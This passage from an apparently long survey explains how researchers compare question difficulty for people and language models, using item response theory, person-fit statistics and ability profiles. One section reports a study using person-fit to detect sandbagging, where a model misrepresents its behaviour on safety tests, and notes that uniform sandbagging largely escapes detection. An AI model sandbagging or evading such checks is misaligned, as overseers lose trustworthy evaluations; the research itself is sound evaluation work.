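Suppose there are two pairs of questions, each with an easy question and a matching hard one. The model's chances of success are 1.0 and 0.6 on the easy questions, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the hard ones. The consistency score is $(1.0\times0.9+0.6\times0.1)/(0.9+0.1)=0.96$, while plain accuracy on the easy questions is 0.80. The score is higher because it gives the first pair nine times the weight of the second. A weakness on an easy question therefore has little effect on the score if the model seldom solves the hard version.

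GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in programming. Small models did much worse, down to 51.0% for Baichuan2-7B. Yang and colleagues compare these scores with 100% for people, but they assumed that figure, setting carelessness aside, and tested no people. Carelessness does matter, since the people in Kelly and colleagues' study got 9.2% of the elementary questions wrong, and a reviewer attributed every error to the person rather than the question.

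The consistency score was higher than plain accuracy on the easy questions for every model, so solving the hard question was some evidence that the model could solve the easy one. It was good evidence for a weak model such as Llama 2 7B, which solved 34.3% of the easy mathematics questions overall but 57.9% when it had solved the hard version. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 96.2% and 96.8%, so solving the hard question added almost no evidence beyond its accuracy on the easy ones.

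GPT-4 Turbo solved 92.8% of the hard mathematics questions. In one run through the 298 pairs, we should therefore expect it to solve the hard question and fail the easy one about nine times ($298\times0.928\times0.032$). Posting those nine cases online could make the model look very strange, even though a small error rate on easy questions is enough to produce them.

However, Yang and colleagues found mathematics pairs on which GPT-4 did better on the hard version than on the easy one. Bad luck alone cannot explain this, because if each step had a fixed chance of going right, adding steps could only lower the chance of success. Something other than the required steps must have made the easy question harder. In one case, the easy question contained an unnecessary number, and GPT-4 reached the right answer but then kept calculating with that number. In another, its plan called for Tuesday's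 dancing time, but its calculation used Thursday's. Yang and colleagues say they do not know the deeper cause.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores may be too high because the models could have seen the public easy questions in training. The method is still the cleanest way to pose the problem, since nobody can object that the easy question required a separate ability.

A puzzle that takes fewer steps is not necessarily easier. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Those 11 moves are not among the 31, so the shorter puzzle is not easier in the sense of requiring only some of the longer one's steps. The model may also have seen far more examples of one puzzle than of the other, and the paper warns against judging difficulty for a model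 without knowing its training data.

### Difficulty for models

To find out which questions are hard for models, one can give many models the same questions and see which ones most of them fail. Li, Chen and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) with 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5. They used four exams whose questions had been field-tested with real students, including questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students. They ranked the questions with item response theory (IRT), which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

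They also defined two rates for the items that people found hardest and easiest. The *Savant Rate* is the share of the hardest third that more than 90% of the models solved, meaning at least 19 of the 21. The *Brittleness Rate* is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half of the models solved.

| Exam | Items | Rank correlation of human and machine difficulty | Items that about 90% of models solved | Savant Rate | Brittleness Rate |
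|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing (USMLE) | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The Savant Rate is most striking on the medical exam, where nearly all the models solved 70.4% of the items that medical students found hardest, not much below the 75.6% for the exam as a whole. A plausible reason is that these questions require a lot of memorised knowledge, which models have much more of than people do. On the other three exams, the models solved the items people found hard noticeably less often than the rest, so the order of difficulty for models was closer to the order for people.

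The Brittleness Rates are very low. Of about 1,400 items, only roughly seven were easy for students but failed by most models. Many items on these exams are hard for people and easy for models, but the reverse is rare.

This does not mean that easy failures are rare in general. The Brittleness Rate does not count an item that one model fails and the other twenty solve. Li and colleagues also used only text and left out the SAT questions that depend on a figure, but most elementary failures now involve pictures. Examiners also have no reason to test what every candidate can do, such as judging whether a book fits on a shelf, so exam questions are a poor place to look for tasks that are trivial for people and hard for models.

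Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated machine difficulty on a much larger scale, using the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They compared it with common stand-ins for human difficulty, such as question length, school grade and number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with machine difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on a set of competition problems. The correlations are weak partly because these stand-ins are cruder measures of human difficulty than the error rates of real students.

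Difficulty rankings based on models' results did hold for new models. When Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels and tested models that had played no part in the ranking, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also suggests that the order of difficulty is largely the same across models. Models often seem to agree more than would be expected by chance, but much of that excess agreement disappears in a statistical analysis that accounts for some questions being harder than others.

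Kordi and colleagues then trained seven small models on one difficulty level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones. Training on the hardest items of one reasoning benchmark even made a model worse at the easy ones. The researchers conclude that a model that does well on hard benchmarks may not do well on easy ones.

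That goes a little further than the experiment, which shows that the gains from training on hard items may not reach easy ones. The models still did better on the easy levels than on the hard ones before training. The result is more worrying for a developer who trains a model almost entirely on very hard problems, since the model's scores on those problems could rise while its scores on easy ones stay the same or fall. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite, that training Llama 3 8B mostly on hard problems made it more consistent, but they sorted the problems by number of steps and tested on a single kind of mathematics.

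### Difficulty for a conventional program

For some logic puzzles, the amount of work a conventional program needs to solve them is an obvious candidate for a measure of difficulty that depends on neither people nor language models. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether this measure predicts how well models do.

The puzzles give a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and ask whether any assignment satisfies them all. Verma built two families of unsatisfiable puzzles that look much alike and have nearly the same number of conditions per variable. On the largest puzzles, a standard solving program hit a median of 5,550 dead ends in one family and 117 in the other. If the puzzles that were harder for the program were also harder for language models, the models should have done better on the family with fewer dead ends.

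Llama 3.3 did better on it by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. On average, the three models did 1.7 points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The amount of work the program had to do didn't predict difficulty for these three models.

But the models may not have been solving the puzzles. Llama 4 got every satisfiable random puzzle right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, as it would by always answering "satisfiable". Verma excluded a fourth model, one that reasons at length, because it gave no usable answer to 78% of the puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that one cannot predict a model's errors from the program's workload, but leaves open whether a model that searched for a solution would find the same puzzles hard.

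### What models encode about human difficulty

Language models have information about which problems people find difficult, so a lack of it does not explain why a model's order of difficulty differs from ours. While a language model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained *linear probes* on these activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights chosen so that the sum predicts some property of the question.

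For problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, the probes predicted human difficulty very well, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.88 across the models tested. For grade-school word problems, where the difficulty ratings came from language models' success rates, the best probe reached only 0.58.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets contain different problems, and it may be harder to rank word problems that are all fairly simple. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the same activations for both predictions and still reports a gap. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The probes predicted success less well when the model reasoned for longer, which makes sense because they use activations from before the model has written anything, so their predictions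 can't reflect what the reasoning will achieve.

Some evidence suggests that models use this information. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of a small mathematics model in the "easy" direction while it solved problems. The model solved more of them, wrote shorter answers and was less likely to get stuck repeating itself. Shifting the activations towards "hard" mostly made its performance worse. They tested only one small model, but Park and colleagues noticed a related pattern in larger ones, which wrote about 100 more tokens (pieces of text) for each extra percentage point of students who had failed a problem.

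When Li and colleagues asked 21 models how hard each exam item would be for students, the answers were much less accurate than a probe's. The average rank correlation with the real difficulty was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. A probe has the advantage of learning from hundreds of rated problems, while these models were given no examples. The models were also bad at predicting their own errors. When a model had failed one item and solved another, it had rated the failed item as harder only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

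A model can contain good information about what people find hard and still fail on different tasks than people do. If an evaluator asks a model whether a task is easy, the answer will be a rather poor estimate of how well people would do on it, and an even poorer estimate of how well the model will do.

### How much of the puzzle comes from the human ordering

Much of the surprise when a model solves a hard problem comes from assuming that problems hard for people are also hard for models. Squaring the correlation between human and model difficulty gives a rough idea of how much variation they share, which was only 2% to 15% in Li and colleagues' four exams and 18% for the Korean mathematics problems when the models reasoned. Learning that most medical students fail a question should barely lower anyone's expectation that a model will get it right, and a model that does so has not done anything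 remarkable compared with other models.

Machine difficulty also makes some easy failures less surprising. The best of 25 models got 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the set that includes the library shelf question, so these questions are hard for models and missing one is normal. But it would be circular to explain the failures by this difficulty, since the questions count as hard for models because models fail them. The difficulty doesn't excuse the failures either, since all 25 models may lack the same ability. To judge how much a failure counts, an evaluator needs to know how often a model with the ability would succeed, but machine difficulty only gives the success rate for models in general.

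Some failures on easy questions remain whether questions are ranked by their difficulty for people or for models. Neither ranking explains why GPT-4 does better on a question than on a part of the same question. In Yang and colleagues' pairs, when GPT-4 Turbo solved the hard question, it failed the easy one about 3% of the time in mathematics and 12% in programming. The rankings also can't explain why a model answers an item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because the item's rank hasn't changed. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' study solved at least one version of every question at least once in sixteen attempts, so most of their remaining errors came from this inconsistency or from small differences between versions.

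Machine difficulty is still useful for deciding which failures to investigate. If most models miss the same question about a photograph, they probably share a weakness. If a model misses an exam question that 19 of 21 models solve, the cause is more likely to be specific to that model or that attempt, and rerunning the question is an easy first check.

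## Ability scores in item response theory, and answer patterns that do not fit them

A percentage score gives every right answer the same credit. A model scores 60% whether it solves the thirty easiest of fifty questions or the thirty hardest. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that Li and colleagues used to rank exam questions, estimates the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question. From these estimates, one can calculate how probable any pattern of answers is, and therefore how surprising it is when a test-taker solves hard questions and fails easy ones.

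### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. A test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, about 88% when ability is 2 units higher and about 12% when it is 2 units lower. The units are called *logits*. The difference $\theta-b$ is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so a difference of 0.69 means odds of two to one and 1.1 means three to one.

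In *Child development with the D-score* (2022), van Buuren and Eekhout use the Rasch model to measure the development of children under two, with milestones such as crawling as the items. In one example, a 15-month-old boy, Rob, does not yet play "give and take", which most children of his age do. This failure lowers his estimated score from 54.3 to 47.1, a drop that corresponds to more than four months of normal development. Another boy, David, passes the same milestone, and his score barely changes because nearly every child of his age would pass.

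The Rasch model is a looser version of the older Guttman scale, as He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *TopicResponse*. On a Guttman scale, test-takers solve every item below their level and none above it, so nobody can solve a harder item and fail an easier one. The Rasch model allows this pattern but usually makes it improbable.

### Five items and two language models

Suppose five items have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Language model A solves only the three easiest, and language model B solves only the three hardest.

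The usual estimate of ability is the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed answers most probable. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer to item $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the number of right answers. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole pattern is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_i\frac{e^{x_i(\theta-b_i)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}}=\frac{e^{r\theta-\sum_i x_ib_i}}{\prod_i(1+e^{\theta-b_i})}.$$

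Setting the derivative of $\ln L$ to zero gives the condition

$$\sum_i\sigma(\theta-b_i)=r.$$

At the estimated ability, the expected number of right answers therefore equals the actual number. Both language models have three right answers, so the equation is the same for both and gives the same estimated ability.

One way to solve it is to start from the log odds of a right answer, $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. At that ability, the expected number of right answers is 2.84, which is 0.16 too low. Dividing 0.16 by the sum of $P(1-P)$ over the five items, 0.84, gives a correction of about 0.18. The new estimate is 0.59, where the expected number is 3.00, so the calculation can stop.

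| Difficulty of the item | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at ability 0.59 | 93% | 83% | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Model B | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

Multiplying the chances gives a probability of 0.24 for A's answers ($0.93\times0.83\times0.64\times0.60\times0.80$) and 0.0006 for B's ($0.07\times0.17\times0.64\times0.40\times0.20$). At every level of ability, A's pattern is exactly $e^6$ (about 403) times as probable as B's, because the two probabilities differ only in the term $\sum_i x_ib_i$, which is −3 for A and 3 for B.

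There are ten ways to get three of the five items right. The Rasch model predicts that 56% of test-takers who get three right will have A's pattern and 0.14%, about one in 720, will have B's.

It may seem odd that such different patterns lead to the same ability. But if the Rasch model is correct, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability, and which items they were adds nothing. B's answers are a reason to doubt that the model is correct for B, and therefore to doubt the estimate of 0.59. (The estimate is rough in any case. With only five items, its standard error is 1.1.)

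### Discrimination, guessing and slips

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a *discrimination* $a$:

$$P=\sigma(a(\theta-b)).$$

When ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 73% if $a=1$ and 88% if $a=2$. The condition for the estimate becomes $\sum_i a_iP_i=\sum_i a_ix_i$, so a right answer counts for more on an item with high discrimination. A and B will generally no longer get the same ability estimate.

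Two more parameters allow for luck and carelessness. The guessing parameter $c$ is the chance that a test-taker with no ability gets the item right, and the slip parameter $s$ is the chance that a test-taker with unlimited ability gets it wrong. With both, the formula is

$$P=c+(1-s-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta-b)).$$

The version with guessing but no slips is called the three-parameter model, and the version with both is called the four-parameter model. The table shows the most probable ability for each of the two language models under each of five assumptions.

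| Assumption about the items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The two hardest items have discrimination 2, the others 1 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| The two easiest items have discrimination 2, the others 1 | 0.41 | −1.11 |
| Guessing parameter of 25% on every item | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| Slip parameter of 10% on every item | 0.71 | plus infinity |

Allowing for guesses or slips hardly changes A's estimate, but it can move B's to either extreme. If guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, B's answers become steadily more probable as its assumed ability falls, so the best explanation is that B has no ability and guessed every answer. The probability of B's pattern is then $0.75^2\times0.25^3\approx0.009$, about fifteen times higher than under the Rasch model. If instead even the best test-takers slip 10% of the time, the best explanation is that B has unlimited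 ability and slipped twice, with a probability of $0.1^2\times0.9^3\approx0.007$.

Software often avoids infinite estimates by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, B's estimated ability is −0.6 when we allow for guessing and 0.8 when we allow for slips. The gap is still large, and B's answers are almost equally probable under the two explanations when each is fitted as well as possible, so five answers are not enough to choose between them.

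The format of the questions can help distinguish guessing from slips. A guessing parameter of 25% is reasonable for a question with four options, but nobody is likely to guess a long proof. If the hard problems B solved were proofs, slips on the easy items would be a more plausible explanation than guessing, although B might also have memorised the proofs or have an ability that the easy items do not test.

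### What the models assume

These models rely on four assumptions:

- *One dimension*: a single ability explains a test-taker's results on all the items.
- *Independence given ability*: among test-takers of the same ability, success on one item says nothing about success on another.
- *Success rises with ability*: more ability never lowers the chance of a right answer.
- *Items that work alike in all groups*: two test-takers of the same ability have the same chance on an item, whichever group they belong to.

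The interpretation of an ability estimate depends on these assumptions, and *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, recommends checking them carefully.

When a model solves hard items and fails easy ones, this mainly casts doubt on the first assumption. If proving theorems and judging photographs require separate abilities, a model can be strong in one and weak in the other, and a single score for both will be misleading. When the difficulties come from people, the pattern also casts doubt on the fourth assumption, because the order of difficulty may be different for models.

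The second assumption can fail in a way that makes the pattern rarer. Van Buuren and Eekhout point out that no child can walk without being able to stand, yet the Rasch model gives a small probability to a child who can walk but not stand. Mathematics questions that share steps should behave similarly, since an AI model that solves the longer question has usually carried out the steps of the shorter one.

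The third assumption is reasonable for abilities but not for propensities such as caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that a model can have too much of such a propensity as well as too little.

When the data do not fit the model, a researcher can either use a more flexible model or remove the items and test-takers that fit badly. Van Buuren and Eekhout choose to adapt the data, and note that the choice has led to heated debates. Removing items can make sense for someone building a child development scale. But an evaluator who wants to know why a language model fails easy questions could end up deleting those questions.

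Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 language models 1,100 medical questions, 100 on each of eleven topics. To get a single dimension, they kept only the 645 questions on which success correlated with a common factor for the topic. For communication skills, they kept only 31 of the 100 questions.

After the removal, a two-parameter model for each topic predicted 83.3% of the answers, up from 81.2%, in a test on pairings of language models and questions that were not used to fit it. The improvement is small, and some of it may have come simply from the test no longer including the questions that were hardest to predict.

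### Putting people and models on the same scale

An item that breaks the fourth assumption has *differential item functioning*. Van Buuren and Eekhout give the example of climbing stairs. A child who grows up without stairs gets no practice, and may fail this milestone despite being as developed as a child who passes it. Treating the failure as a sign of slow development would be unfair.

Even among language models alone, translating a question may change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult questions are in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions tested differed significantly in difficulty, even after a correction for general differences between the languages. The average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 24% or 76%.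 On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, 31.8% of the questions differed significantly, and the average shift was 1.50 logits.

The differences between people and models can be larger, as the weak correlations in Li and colleagues' exams suggest. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models' answers to estimate how hard items are for people. The typical error was 1.90, on items whose human difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. For comparison, giving all five items in the example above a difficulty of 0 would produce a typical error of only 1.41. The models may still have put the items in the right order, because the error would also be large if every item had been much easier for them than for people.

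If only a few items work differently for people and models, an evaluator can use the other items as *anchors* to put both on the same scale. But to choose them, the evaluator has to know which items are equally hard for people and models of the same ability, and estimating that ability already requires anchors.

Suppose the difficulties in the five-item example were estimated from people's answers. An evaluator who used the two easiest items as anchors would place Model B far below an average person, because B failed both, while one who used the two hardest would place it far above, because B solved both. A measurement should not depend so much on the choice of items, and in this case the question of whether B is more able than a person may have no correct answer. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which fits a model to people and question-answering systems together, also finds a single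 scale from easy to hard too limiting for telling them apart.

### Measuring person-fit

*Person-fit* statistics measure how probable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. There are many, and three are enough to show how they work.

The simplest measure of misfit is the number of *Guttman errors*, which are pairs of items where the test-taker failed the easier one and solved the harder one. Model A has none. Model B failed two items that were easier than all three it solved, so it has $2\times3=6$, the maximum for three right answers out of five. Counting these errors doesn't require an ability estimate, but it weights every error equally, whether the failed item was slightly easier or much easier than the solved one.

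*Outfit* takes the size of the surprise into account. For each item, one squares the difference between the answer (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success, and divides by $P(1-P)$. Outfit is the average over the $n$ items:

$$\text{outfit}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{(x_i-P_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)}.$$

The expected value is 1. Model A has an outfit of 0.35, so its answers are even more orderly than the Rasch model predicts. Model B has an outfit of 4.9, and more than half of B's total comes from the easiest item, which it had a 93% chance of solving. *Infit*, a related measure, gives less weight to items that are very easy or very hard for the test-taker, and B's infit is lower, at 3.2.

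The third measure, $l_z$, starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability and compares it with what one would expect at that ability:

$$l_z=\frac{\ln L(\theta)-\mathrm{E}[\ln L(\theta)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\ln L(\theta)]}}.$$

In the example, $\ln L$ is −1.43 for A and −7.43 for B. The expected value is −2.53 and the standard deviation is 1.11, which gives an $l_z$ of 1.0 for A and −4.4 for B. Large negative values mean the answers fit badly.

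If one knew the true ability and the test were long, $l_z$ would roughly follow a standard bell curve. But an evaluator has to estimate the ability from the same answers, which makes the answers look a little more predictable than they are. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that $l_z$ then varies less than the bell curve implies, so the usual cut-offs flag too few test-takers. In 2001 the statistician Tom Snijders proposed a correction that solves this for long tests. In the example, it only changes B's $l_z$ from −4.43 to −4.52.

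The bigger problem in the example is that the test is so short. On a bell curve, a value as low as −4.4 would turn up about once in 200,000, but among test-takers with three right answers, B's pattern turns up about once in 720. With so few items, it is better to calculate the exact probability.

### Odd patterns in people

People produce such patterns for many reasons, and *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) lists several. On a mathematics test, a person may have guessed, cheated or approached the questions differently from everyone else. On a health questionnaire, a person may be distracted, unmotivated or exaggerating, or may really have severe problems in one area of life and none in the others. Person-fit statistics show that the answers are unusual but do not identify the cause.

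The pattern is uncommon in people but not extremely rare. Van Buuren and Eekhout calculated person-fit for 16,538 measurements of Dutch children. Outfit was above 3, the customary cut-off, in 446 of them (2.7%), and infit was above 3 in only 43 (0.3%).

Many of these children were probably not unusual. A 15-month-old is tested on about five milestones. If a child has a 96.6% chance of passing one of them but fails it, perhaps because of a bad moment, that single failure adds about 28 to the sum and puts the outfit above 5.

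The base rate also depends on the test and the cut-off. Felt and colleagues found atypical answers in 18 of 394 people (4.6%) treated for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. They used a quality-of-life questionnaire and a cut-off of ±2 on a version of $l_z$. None of the patients had an unusual total score, so looking at totals alone would have missed all 18.

### Person-fit on safety tests

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The items measure safety behaviour rather than capability. They test, for example, whether a model refuses a harmful request, answers a harmless one that looks harmful, or avoids repeating a common falsehood. A "right" answer is the behaviour the benchmark rewards, and an "easy" item is one where nearly every model behaves that way.

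The researchers compared models with one to four parameters per item. The two-parameter model fitted clearly better than the Rasch model, because item discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, adding a guessing parameter helped on only one benchmark and adding a slip parameter helped on none.

This is weak evidence that language models do not guess or slip on capability tests. A request for help with a crime is not a multiple-choice question, so there are no options to guess from. The data also covered thousands of items but fewer than 200 models, which is very little for estimating three or four numbers per item. The four-parameter models sometimes fit the data worse than the three-parameter ones, which should be impossible and means that the software had not found the best solution.

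They then tested whether person-fit can detect sandbagging, meaning here that a model's test answers misrepresent its usual behaviour. They flagged any model with an $l_z$ below −0.87, a cut-off that also flags 10% of genuine models. On a standard bell curve, the lowest 10% fall below −1.28, so the $l_z$ values were probably less spread out than the curve implies, as Sinharay would expect.

Person-fit flagged at least 80% of runs in every version of the experiment when a model misrepresented itself on only some items, but only 35% when it did so on all of them. Selective sandbagging produces an unusual mix of answers, while a model that changes its behaviour uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases, but this requires a reliable earlier estimate.

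A false-positive rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in twenty sandbags selectively and the test catches 90% of those that do. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 that sandbag and 95 of the 950 that do not. About two thirds of the flagged models would not be sandbagging, so a flag is little more than a reason to look more closely at the answers.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic. Each comes from only about thirty runs, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether the method would catch a model trained to evade it. Research on people who fill in questionnaires without reading them has a similar problem. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which person-fit and related measures caught far fewer real careless respondents than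 simulated ones who answered at random.

### Odd patterns on medical questions

Luo and colleagues looked for similar patterns in capability tests. They sorted their medical questions into five levels of difficulty by how well the 71 language models answered them, then checked whether each model's success rate fell from each level to the next harder one. GPT-5's did, but OpenAI's Codex Mini, the third-best model overall, solved 88.5% of the easiest questions and 98.1% of those one level up.

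Luo and colleagues list many models with such a reversal, but some of the reversals are tiny. Claude 3 Opus is listed for scoring 0.5 percentage points higher at the second level than at the first, which could easily be chance. The researchers recommend testing all the listed models for sensitivity to question format, but write that the cause of the reversals remains an open question. One possible cause is that some models did not reply with a single letter as instructed, since the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as failures.

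Luo and colleagues also calculated $l_z$ for each model on each topic. Weak models had more unusual patterns than strong ones, and those that had solved three or more very hard questions in a topic mostly fell below the cut-off of −1.96. Luo and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent behaviour that depends on format. But the questions were multiple choice, and a model that guesses will get some very hard ones right. The two-parameter model has no guessing parameter, so it assigns these lucky guesses too low a probability.

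### Failures that all models share

Person-fit depends on whose answers the difficulties come from. Suppose an evaluator calibrated the five difficulties in the example on people, and most language models answer as B does. Most models would then fit badly. If the evaluator calibrated the difficulties on models instead, the two items that people find easiest would become the hardest.

In the extreme case where the order is exactly reversed, B's pattern is the most probable one for a test-taker with three right answers. It has no Guttman errors, an outfit of 0.35 and an $l_z$ of 1.0. The pattern of model A, which solved what people find easy, now looks unusual, although both models' answers are the same as before.

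When an evaluator calibrates difficulty on models, a failure that all models share is therefore not misfit. The question about the library shelf would count as a hard item, and a model that missed it would get an ordinary person-fit statistic. The same goes for the few exam questions that students find easy and most models fail, on which Li and colleagues base their Brittleness Rate.

An item that every model fails drops out of the analysis, because no finite difficulty fits it and the answers don't show which model is better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues followed normal practice in removing all items on which the models did not differ. This practice means that an IRT analysis that includes only models can't reveal the weaknesses they all share.

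Calibrating on models is still the right way to find out whether a particular model has a problem such as tampering or memorised answers. To find out what models in general lack compared with people, an evaluator needs to know how people do on the same items.

A very good statistical fit doesn't rule out such shared weaknesses. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including programming, mathematics and office work. An agent is a language model and the software through which it acts. The Rasch model assigns each agent one ability score and each task one difficulty score.

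Krsteski and Meyer measured the fit by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher value of $\theta-b$ than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the Rasch model reached 0.937. Part of the improvement over guessing comes from some agents being better than others. When Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715. The rest comes from the tasks' difficulties, so broadly the same tasks seem to have been hard for different agents.

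This is good evidence against the idea that agents succeed and fail without any order, but weaker evidence that they have only one ability. Krsteski and Meyer calculated the AUC on the same results they used to fit the model, which makes the fit look better than it would on new results. Most agents had also attempted only a small part of the tasks. The AUC can be high even if the model is often wrong about tasks of medium difficulty, because success on very easy tasks and failure on very hard ones are easy to predict.

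The agreement also does not show that the hard tasks are hard for a good reason. Krsteski and Meyer point out that a task's fitted difficulty can reflect anything that affects the agents' success, such as how familiar the task is or whether it is feasible at all. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Agents succeeded on one only 9% of the time, which gave it a high difficulty of 2.58, but an OpenAI audit found that its description left out necessary information. They succeeded on the other 72% of the time, which gave it a low difficulty of −2.35, and the audit discussed it as an example of contamination. Both difficulties looked ordinary, and the problems were found only through the audit.

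## One general ability or a profile of separate abilities

A single ability score can't describe a language model that is strong in one ability and weak in another. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in reasoning and −1 in judging pictures, on the logit scale of the Rasch model. It then has a 73% chance of proving a theorem of difficulty 2 and a 27% chance of correctly judging a photograph of difficulty 0. The model is more likely to succeed at the harder task, which is consistent because the two tasks require different abilities.

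A set of such numbers, one for each kind of demand, is an *ability profile*. Explaining failures this way can be too easy, because anyone can invent a new ability after each surprising failure and say the model lacks it. The explanation is much more useful if an evaluator can measure the profile on some tasks and then use it to predict success on others.

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

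In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. Its third ability exceeds the demand by 3, but whether that surplus can make up for the shortfall of 2 in the second depends on how abilities combine.

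Abilities are *compensatory* if a lot of one can make up for a lack of another. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, someone who can't see a person's face properly may still recognise them by voice. Abilities are *non-compensatory* if the task requires each of them. For example, excellent arithmetic won't help someone solve a word problem in a language they can't read.

Let $a_i$ be the model's level of ability $i$ and $d_i$ the level that the task demands. A simple compensatory model adds up the differences before turning them into a probability, while a simple non-compensatory one multiplies the separate chances:

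$$P_{\text{comp}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_i (a_i-d_i)\Big),\qquad P_{\text{non}}=\prod_i \sigma(a_i-d_i).$$

Both models include only the abilities that the task demands, here the second and third. The compensatory model puts the chance of success at $\sigma(-2+3)$, or 73%, and the non-compensatory one puts it at $0.12\times0.95$, or 11%. So the prediction of failure is right only if the third ability can't make up for a shortfall in the second. In that case, no improvement in the third ability could raise the chance above 12%, but increasing the second from 2 to 5 would raise it to 70%.

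How abilities combine also affects what an evaluator can conclude when a model solves a hard item. If the model must meet every demand of the item, solving it is evidence that the model has all the abilities involved, and failing shows only that at least one was too low. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the model may have solved the item despite lacking one of those abilities. For instance, a model with poor spatial reasoning might solve a hard geometry problem by turning it into algebra. The solution would then be weak evidence that the model could do an easy spatial task where algebra doesn't help.

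### How ADeLe builds a profile

Zhou and colleagues' method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study that introduced difficulty concordance. *Nature* published the ADeLe paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

The method starts with 18 written rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, a child must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. The task might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

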